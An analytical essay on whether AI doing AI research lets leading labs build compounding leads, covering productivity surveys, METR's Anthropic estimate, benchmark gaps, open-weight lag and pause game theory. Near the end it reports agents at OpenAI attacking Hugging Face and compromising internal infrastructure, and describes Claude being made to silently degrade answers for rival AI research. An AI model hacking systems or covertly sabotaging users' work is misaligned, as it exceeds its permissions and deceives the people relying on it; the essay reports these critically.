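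The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark call this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the figure measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Favaro and Clark think the true gain was somewhat lower.

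Anthropic also tests Claude on research by giving each new model code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the 52-fold result does not mean a real training run would speed up as much. The comparison between models is more useful because they all started from the same code.

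In April 2026 Anthropic published the results of giving a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing, or about $22 an hour. The agents' running time was ten times the researchers' working time if each researcher worked 40 hours. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

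Deciding what to try next is closer to the work that labs still need people for. To test Claude on this, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed Claude the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

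The researchers had gone wrong at all of these moments, so they were easier to beat than usual. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. At those rates, Claude would beat the researcher more than half the time only if the researcher went wrong at over two-thirds of all moments. A lab that wanted Claude's advice only at those moments would also have to identify them in advance.

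### Three scenarios

Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures:

1. The trend stalls, and today's AI spreads through the economy. This could happen because good research judgment doesn't come from more chips and data, or because chips and energy run short. They think it unlikely.
2. Efficiency gains keep compounding. AI does most of the work of developing AI, while people set directions and judge results. A company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. They think the evidence points towards this future.
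3. AI systems become able to design and build their successors. Progress then depends on how much compute is available and how quickly AI finds more efficient methods, and people mostly oversee and check the work.

The first scenario, a stall, would give followers time to catch up. In the second, any organisation that uses the AI becomes more efficient, so a lab's advantage would depend on how much better its private models were than the ones it sold. The third would favour whichever lab had the most chips. Favaro and Clark don't predict that one lab will leave the others behind in any of these scenarios.

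### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had met its goal of having an automated research intern by that month. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI judged its own success, and its definition leaves out the hundreds of thousands of chips in Altman's original goal.

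By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of running time, for every workday of human labour. Until June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. The August figure comes to about 25 agent-hours per human workday, roughly what each researcher would get by leaving one agent on day and night. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of "research output" for each human day. That overstates the figure, because an agent can run for eight hours and produce nothing useful.

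The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If spending reflects how useful agents are to each person, a minority of staff benefit from them much more than the rest. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew significantly over that time, so agents can't account for the whole increase. Some less formal evidence is easier to interpret. Fewer researchers now come to the office hours that several teams set up to help with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

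The agents still need a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. OpenAI measured this by amount of text, which is a poor measure because a good decision about what to try next may fit in one sentence. But OpenAI also states that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, which agrees with Anthropic's account.

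### What trials outside the labs found

Staff may be bad at judging how much AI helps them. In METR's first trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced developers listed real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

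The slowdown is weak evidence about a frontier lab in 2026, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, fewer than half had used the trial's main coding tool before, and they knew their own projects extremely well. Their beliefs about the effect of AI on their speed were off by about 40 percentage points. That error is more worrying for Anthropic's poll, because better models don't obviously make people better at estimating how long a task would have taken without AI.

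METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI cut task time by 18% for ten developers from the first trial and by 4% for the new recruits, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. As AI gets more useful, fewer developers are willing to work without it. Some refused to take part for this reason, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One completed none of the tasks on which AI was not allowed.

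Measuring only the work people give to AI has the opposite problem, because people tend to give agents the tasks that agents are good at. METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long an engineer would have needed for the work in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times.

In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. One likely reason is that people use AI for tasks that used to be too slow to bother with, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. AI may cut such a task from a week to an hour, but the dashboard may not matter much. The estimates of value may also be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a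 tenfold increase on two or more questions, and METR was confident that the two whose public results it could inspect had overstated theirs.

METR recommends that labs ask managers about value. METR (2026) had already found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way the questions were framed. The March poll had a much larger sample, but respondents still had to imagine working without AI.

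### How eight times the code can be a small speed-up

If each improvement to a model still needed the same amount of code, eight times the code would mean eight times as many improvements. The speed-up can be much smaller only if engineers now write more code for each improvement. Some of that code does work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic would hardly have spent that much of an engineer's time on the fixes, so they were probably worth less than four years of work.

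Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic models, the eightfold increase in code means coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. As a rough illustration, if a researcher's output is proportional to code^⅓ × other work^⅔, eight times the code doubles output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a lower outside estimate, that AI tools help engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as much as working 1.6 times as fast would.

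Code review is the first bottleneck Anthropic names, and other companies have the same problem. *Vibe Coding (2026)*, a review of research on AI programming, cites data on 22,000 developers in which review time, bugs and incidents grew several times faster than the gains from AI. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would reject roughly half the agent-written fixes that pass the automatic tests in a popular benchmark. Review may get easier to automate, though. Anthropic found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

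Agents also produce more possible projects than a lab can pursue, so people spend more of their time choosing among them. Favaro and Clark report a rapid increase in ideas and tools at Anthropic, far more than it can follow up. OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate. It also expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

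Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much gets lost between a researcher's output and a lab's progress. Cotra, who works at METR, assumes that labour and computing for experiments are equally important to finding better algorithms. The rate at which a lab improves its algorithms then rises only with the square root of its research labour. Better algorithms are also only part of progress, because labs keep adding chips for training. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, which implies that they used to supply between half and two-thirds of progress. The same assumptions give the following results:

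| True increase in research labour from AI | Speed of algorithmic progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 to 1.3 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 to 1.7 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.1 to 2.4 times |

If Anthropic's staff produced four times as much in March, its models should have been improving at least one and a half times as fast. If half of that gain was wishful thinking or low-value work, the result is close to Amodei's estimates that spring. His February figure of 15–20% is therefore compatible with a large increase in code and with staff who feel several times as productive.

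### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but didn't pay it.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work.

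The estimate is still higher than many people expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic published its own estimate of at least 1.5 times.

The cause is less certain than the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it now, though METR thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI, so outsiders can't check this part of the argument.

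Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a lab also uses chips to test ideas, separately from its main training runs. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, so quadrupling labour alone makes progress 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling both makes it 4 times as fast. Allowing for the extra chips brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

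If Tadepalli is right, AI still helped cause the speed-up, since it made the extra chips worth buying. But the speed-up would then depend on Anthropic continuing to find money for research chips, and a rival with enough money could do the same. The 80% estimate would be much better evidence for a loop in which AI drives its own improvement.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that the company reaches it when capabilities improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed an early-warning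 threshold, but agreed that their risk of causing a catastrophe was low.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but that doesn't show the acceleration will sustain itself. Cotra points out that because ideas get harder to find, AI has to provide an ever larger boost to maintain the new pace. She guesses that doubling progress now takes roughly ten times as much research labour as before. Anthropic's staff informally put their gain from internal models at about 12 times, which would be enough to double progress, but METR's trials are a good reason not to rely on that number.

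### Why a lab's speed-up doesn't measure its lead

Anthropic's rivals may have sped up just as much. If one of them also doubled its pace a few months later, Anthropic's lead over it would stop growing, but METR's estimate for Anthropic would not change.

OpenAI also seems to have been speeding up, because its agents' running time passed its human researchers' working time in the summer of 2026. But no one can convert OpenAI's agent-workdays into points on Anthropic's index or into code per engineer. Hassabis expected "clear gains" in the speed of research at Google DeepMind and its competitors, but that expectation is even harder to compare with the other measures.

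METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times when it includes models from other developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR gives two possible explanations other than Anthropic pulling away from slower rivals. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

Public benchmarks, which cover several labs, show the whole field speeding up. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which several companies now make. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Public benchmarks also leave out the unreleased models that labs use for their own research, where a growing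 lead would appear first.

To find out whether Anthropic's lead was growing, someone would have to test the best internal models at several labs on the same tasks, and repeat the tests months later. The labs have a strong reason not to share what these tests would reveal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right about that, part of its advantage is knowledge that rivals could use as soon as they learned it.

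## How far ahead the leaders were by December 2026

If leads in AI reinforce themselves, the second-best lab should take longer and longer to reach the leader's level as AI does more of the research, and the labs behind it should take longer still. AI agents have done a growing share of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI since early 2025, so there are almost two years of public test scores to compare with that prediction.

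### First place since January 2025

Epoch AI lists every model that set a record on its Capabilities Index when it came out. First place changed hands five times between January 2025 and the start of September 2026, and OpenAI held it for about 80% of that period. Google took the lead from OpenAI in March 2025 and held it for 16 days, then took it again in November and held it for 23 days. Anthropic took the lead on 9 June 2026 with Claude Fable 5.

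Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the record score has risen by about 14 points a year, or one point in a little less than a month. The table uses that rate to convert the gap between the best and second-best labs into time. The last row uses scores from Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Date | Best lab | Second-best lab | Gap in points | Gap in months |
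|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | OpenAI | Google | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| 1 April 2025 | Google | OpenAI | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 1 July 2025 | OpenAI | Google | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 1 October 2025 | OpenAI | Anthropic | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 1 January 2026 | OpenAI | Google | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 1 April 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| 1 July 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 23 October 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI (tied) | | 0 | 0 |

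The gap was largest at the start, when OpenAI was the only lab on the list with reasoning models. DeepSeek's R1 cut it to 3 points within three weeks.

Leads also lasted longer before AI did much research. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 held the record for about a year after March 2023, and that the next longest lead by a single model, o1's, lasted a little over three months. Fewer companies were competing in 2023, so this is poor evidence that automation shortens leads, but a simple version of the claim predicts the opposite pattern. A lab can also stay in front by beating its own record, as OpenAI did for seven months in 2025 and again for the six months before Fable 5.

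Most of these gaps are smaller than the error in the scores. Epoch's 90% range for a recent model is about three points either way, so GPT-5.5 Pro may really have been better than Fable 5. First place has probably changed several more times since September. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between labs since March 2023, while Epoch's list, which runs to the start of September, has only nine.

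Who leads also depends on the subject. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put OpenAI's model two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind it on software engineering, which labs rely on heavily for automated research. In November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, one of them recursive self-improvement, but judged it bad at software engineering. That month GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were the top two on Epoch's index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

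### The labs further back

Hassabis said in April 2026 that three or four leading labs were starting to pull away from the rest. As a rough check, the table uses Epoch's scores to show how many points each lab's best public model was behind the record in October 2025, when METR thinks Anthropic's progress began to speed up, and in September 2026.

| Lab | Points behind, 1 October 2025 | Points behind, 1 September 2026 |
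|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0.8 |
| Moonshot (maker of the Kimi models) | 9.4 | 5.2 |
| Google | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Alibaba | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| xAI | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek | 5.0 | 7.3 |
| Meta | 17.0 | 7.3 |

Anthropic and OpenAI did pull somewhat further ahead. The third-best lab was 3.1 points behind the leader at the start and 5.2 at the end. Google, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek lost ground, while Moonshot and Meta gained a lot. But in October, Mantell and Stewart put Google's new Gemini 4 Argon only 3 points behind, the closest Google had been since February.

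METR found that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed. At that rate, Anthropic would have gained about ten months of ordinary progress on OpenAI over eleven months if OpenAI had kept to its old pace. But on Epoch's index it gained 3.8 points, or a little over three months. Either OpenAI sped up too, or the public scores don't reflect much of Anthropic's gain.

Ordinary users see even smaller differences between the models. Stanford HAI (2026) reported that in March Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of each other on Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. Arena's rating system is similar to the one used for chess players. Under the chess formula, Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that voters would have preferred its answer about 53% of the time. Voters may not notice the differences that matter for AI research, though, since few of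 them ask for help with training models.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how far a follower can get without the leaders' money. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a closed model, one available only from its developer, first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one was Amazon's Ergo, whose score Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

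This lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so it is fairer to compare models on the day their weights came out. By that measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in January 2025, Kimi K3 95 days in July 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days in November and Ergo 175 days in December. These are selected models, but the lag shows no steady trend across them.

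The method is sensitive to small score differences because record scores rise in jumps. The 71-day lag for Llama 3.1 is measured from the release of GPT-4o, but Llama 3.1 scored 0.17 points higher than GPT-4o on Epoch's index. The first closed model to match Llama 3.1 came out five weeks after GPT-4o, and measuring from that release cuts the lag to 33 days. The same change cuts R1's lag from 130 days to 34. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* used the same kind of look-back to predict that open models would catch up on that date, but Raschka found them three months behind that day.

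Averages over several models are steadier:

| Source | Period | What it covers | Average or estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Late 2025 | General capability | 3 months (7 points) |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General capability | 4 months (8 points) |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for earlier open models, so the lag shrank on its tests. Epoch found a longer lag in October, but it used different tests, so its result doesn't show that the lag has grown again. The best open model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored between two OpenAI models released in March and April.

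Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the general gap between open and closed models at five points in September and found that it "resets every release cycle". Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, also estimated that the length of task a model can complete was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but small errors in the rates would change that date a great deal.

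These comparisons may understate the leaders' advantage. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with secret questions. A lab can tune a model to a public test, on purpose or by accident. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks closed models are usually more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores. But he was surprised, according to 4o4 AI, that closed models "did not show a growing capability margin over open models" even though their developers had so much more compute.

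China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If that is enough revenue to stay within several months of the leaders, spillovers must be strong, or money must matter less than the leaders think. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert suggests one way closed labs could pull ahead, which is to keep training their models directly on feedback from users. That would give the most popular lab a network effect, which Amodei told Patel he didn't expect in AI.

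### Models that only their makers can use

On 23 April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was 5.8 points ahead of Anthropic's best public model, a lead of five months at the usual rate of progress. Anthropic took first place 47 days later with Fable 5. It probably didn't do five months' work in those seven weeks. Fable 5 was a model for general use in the same class as the restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic already had in April, so OpenAI may never have had a five-month lead.

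This may also explain why Amodei told Chang at the end of April that Anthropic was far ahead, when the public index showed it well behind. But the private lead wasn't obviously large either. On Epoch's cybersecurity index, Mythos Preview scored 165 and GPT-5.5, which customers could buy the same month, scored 162. AISI counted both models among the largest jumps it had seen in cybersecurity.

OpenAI's researchers also seem to have had a head start. Their median daily spending on coding agents roughly quadrupled between July and late August. The software developer Willison (2026) guessed that the jump came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, they had it for perhaps six weeks before anyone outside the company.

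By November the gap between private and public models had apparently grown. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Recent breakthroughs, including in AI research, had shocked researchers, and staff were arguing about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

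Labs can hide a lead completely by holding models back. Suppose one lab finishes a model in January, another finishes an equally good one in April, and both release in May. They would look tied to the public, even though the first lab had spent three months using its model for research while its rival had nothing as good. In the two-lab model, that kind of secrecy makes a lead more likely to compound.

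Keeping models unreleased can also hide the lack of a lead. Mills' sources described powerful unreleased models at both OpenAI and Anthropic but did not say which company's were better. Outside companies can sometimes use these models too. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, notes that an outside company's research system proved a conjecture about quantum computing with an unreleased Anthropic model. However, Anthropic decides who gets this access and is unlikely to choose OpenAI.

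### How progress reaches rivals

There is very little good data on staff moves between labs. According to a February 2026 entry in the Longterm Wiki, a weak source, Anthropic was eight times as likely to hire someone from OpenAI as to lose someone to it. OpenAI was then first on Epoch's index, so knowledge was moving from the leader to a follower. Anthropic was in front four months later, though the hiring may have had nothing to do with that. If the imbalance has continued since Anthropic caught up, it no longer mainly helps a follower.

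Experienced people alone aren't enough to match the leading labs. Former OpenAI employees founded Thinking Machines, but according to FutureSearch, its best models scored 25 and 26 on another index in October 2026, while the top five scored 54 to 58. Xiaomi, better known for its phones, had an open-weight model at 46. Thinking Machines also has far less money and computing power than OpenAI, which suggests that expertise is hard to use without both.

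DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic all released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first ones. On Epoch's list, Google's came a day after DeepSeek's R1, and Anthropic's came five weeks after R1. Epoch's dates don't show whether these labs learned from OpenAI's publications, from using its models, or from work they had already begun. OpenAI had the most important new method of the period to itself for less than half a year, and the capability gap began to close even sooner.

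Training on a leader's outputs is harder to detect. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of doing it on a large scale. The difference between their models' scores on public and secret benchmarks fits the accusation, since a model that has learned from another's answers might do well on familiar questions and worse on new ones. Training too much on public tests would produce the same pattern. In either case, some of the progress that followers seem to make by copying may be only in test scores.

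### Anthropic's limits on building rival AI

Rivals can also use the leader's coding model for their own research. But Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models. According to the system card passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic also added safeguards when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. These made Claude less effective at frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips.

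These safeguards were meant to be invisible, unlike those for requests about hacking or biology, where a weaker model could answer instead and the user would know. Claude would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer worse by changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity, or swapping in a lightly retrained version. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

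Anthropic's reason was that recent models could speed up their own development. A ban in the terms of service restrains only the customers who obey it, and the company wanted to avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". Anthropic thus came close to admitting that its tools are a significant source of spillover. Its reasoning also suggests that it thought it could reduce the spillover much more cheaply than by cutting off customers, as it had done in China.

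Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research its maker disliked. Customers could not tell sabotage from an ordinary mistake. He later added that Anthropic had walked back the policy after widespread outrage among researchers.

Willison also quotes a different complaint from the AI researcher Jeremy Howard. Howard pointed out that Anthropic let itself use the best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so AI would keep advancing and power would become more unequal. He argued that a lab that wanted to slow self-improvement would give others its top model and promise not to use it for its own AI research, which he said would, by definition, stop the frontier from advancing.

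That last step doesn't follow. Other labs could use the top model to build a better one, and the lab that succeeded would then have to stop using its new model. The frontier would still advance, but no leader could use its lead to move faster. Howard doesn't want to slow self-improvement down. His rule is the clearest proposal for preventing a self-reinforcing lead, but labs have no obvious reason to adopt it, because a lab would have to give up its best research tool as soon as it took the lead.

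Hidden safeguards probably wouldn't have held rivals back for long. OpenAI and Google have their own strong coding models, and a smaller lab could ask Claude for ordinary-looking code without sharing the parts that would reveal its purpose. Such safeguards would matter more if Anthropic's model became much better at research than any other model on the market.

### What would settle the question

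The record is evidence against the strong claim that using AI for research was already enough to make a lab pull away from its rivals by 2026. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that leads start to compound once AI does most of the research. For most of the period, the speed-ups Amodei estimated were too small to have a clear effect on Epoch's index.

OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. If both compute growth rates continued, the ratio of Anthropic's compute budget to OpenAI's would rise by a third each year. That could widen a lead even if the two companies' automated researchers were equally good.

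Measuring the lag between the labs' internal models would settle whether the lead reinforces itself. An outside evaluator could set several levels of ability in advance, including on AI research tasks, and record when each lab's best internal model first reached each one. If the second lab was two months behind at the first level, four at the next and seven at the third, the lead would be reinforcing itself, but a constant two-month lag would mean it wasn't. The evaluator would need at least three levels, because a single late training run could double the lag from one level to the next.

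The labs might agree to share dates, perhaps after a delay of a few months, because dates reveal much less than the research details Anthropic removed from METR's report. As a simpler first step, labs could state in every system card when their own researchers began using the model. Outsiders could then correct the public scores for the time each lab had kept its model to itself, although this would not help with models a lab never releases.

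## June to December 2026: what the belief implies for slowing down

Labs have to decide how fast to develop AI before anyone knows whether a lead is self-reinforcing. In the second half of 2026, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic said that AI progress should slow down. But a lab that expects the leader's advantage to keep growing has a strong reason not to slow down alone.

### Why waiting gets more expensive

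Suppose one lab pauses while its rival carries on with AI doing all of its research. If the returns to research are those Chan and colleagues used, and the rival's software first doubles in four and a half months, its monthly improvement rises from about 15% in the first month of the pause to 21% in the sixth and 41% in the twelfth.

The lasting effect of a pause depends on whether leads compound. Suppose the leader's system is twice as good as its rival's, and a one-month pause lets the rival gain 19%, which is a month's progress when capability doubles every four months. In the two-lab illustration where the gap grows, the leader's system would be 4 times as good as the rival's after 2.3 years without the pause, but only 2.8 times as good with it, so the rival's 19% gain grows to 41%. In the version where spillovers close the gap, the same gain shrinks to 9%.

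A lab that believes in compounding will see even a short pause as a loss that keeps growing. The loss will seem greatest once AI does most of the research, which is also when people have the least time to notice that something has gone wrong. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that self-improvement had begun across the industry and "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems".

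### Stopping alone and stopping together

A made-up example shows how much the belief matters. Two equal labs compete for a market worth 100, and a disaster would leave both with nothing. The chance of disaster is 40% if both race, 30% if only one does, and 10% if both stop for long enough to make their systems safer. Labs that make the same choice split the market equally. A lab that stops alone gets 10% of the market if leads compound and 40% if they don't.

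| What the labs do | Expected payoff if leads compound | Expected payoff if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 30 each | 30 each |
| One races, one stops | 63 for the racer, 7 for the other | 42 for the racer, 28 for the other |
| Both stop | 45 each | 45 each |

If leads compound, each lab scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 30 points, although both would prefer the 45 they would get if both stopped. If leads don't compound, a lab that expects its rival to stop does better by stopping too, and it loses only 2 points if the rival races instead.

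With the other numbers fixed, stopping alone makes sense in the compounding case only if the risk of disaster from both labs racing is above 86%, compared with 44% in the other case.

Verification can make a joint stop hold even if leads compound. Suppose a lab that secretly keeps going gets 63 if nobody notices, but only 30 if its rival finds out and resumes racing. On average, cheating then gets the lab less than the 45 from an honest stop if the chance of getting caught is above about 55%.

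Better monitoring doesn't always help, though. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, summarises *Racing to Ruin*, a paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia about two firms whose development work could cause a disaster that ends the profits of both. If monitoring is precise enough, both firms eventually stop, but each prefers to stop only after confirming that the other has. When news of a stop arrives faster, a firm loses less by waiting for it, so at middling levels of trust more transparency can at first make an early stop less likely. If each firm doubts that the other is rational enough to reciprocate, they race until the disaster happens.

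### Anthropic's conditional pause

In June, Anthropic described a pause that other frontier labs would verifiably have to join. This condition reflects much the same view of stopping alone. One lab could pause immediately, but that would achieve much less, because it would change which lab was in front without creating the wider deliberation that Anthropic thinks is missing.

A meaningful pause would need several well-funded labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Someone would have to decide what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic thinks a pause would be harder to police than limits on nuclear missiles, because training runs are easier to hide than silos and the chips have many other uses. The incentive to cheat would be "enormous", since whoever continued "could inherit the lead".

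If labs can still catch up, a lab that honored a slowdown could later retake the lead from one that cheated. Anthropic doesn't say how long the cheating lab would stay ahead. Its argument doesn't depend on leads compounding, but it would be much stronger if they did.

Anthropic had already acted on this reasoning. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February the company dropped its promise never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop while competitors continued.

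A lab risks little by making a conditional promise when nobody expects the condition to be met, and Nolan thought a joint pause unlikely with three of the main labs preparing to sell shares. Such promises are still useful, because two labs that have both made one need only a way to check on each other, whereas OpenAI's old Charter promise to help a rival that was close to building AGI required one lab to stop competing.

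### OpenAI's pause, and where the computing went

OpenAI on its own stopped some of its training that summer, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, on the latest models it meant to release, while other research continued. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing used for reinforcement learning on its newest Astra-class models went to testing safety and security improvements.

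On 7 August OpenAI added more restrictions because early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that total computing in those workloads fell by only about 2%.

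OpenAI explains that chips remain valuable when a lab can't use them for one purpose, so researchers find another. This wasn't cheating, because OpenAI was restricting Astra for security reasons and had not promised to do less research. But an inspector who looked only at Astra would have seen a cut of more than half, even though the lab as a whole barely slowed down. An agreement that covered only named models would have the same weakness, especially if methods developed on other models also work on the restricted ones. To slow a lab down, an agreement would have to limit its total computing for research or the kinds of research it does.

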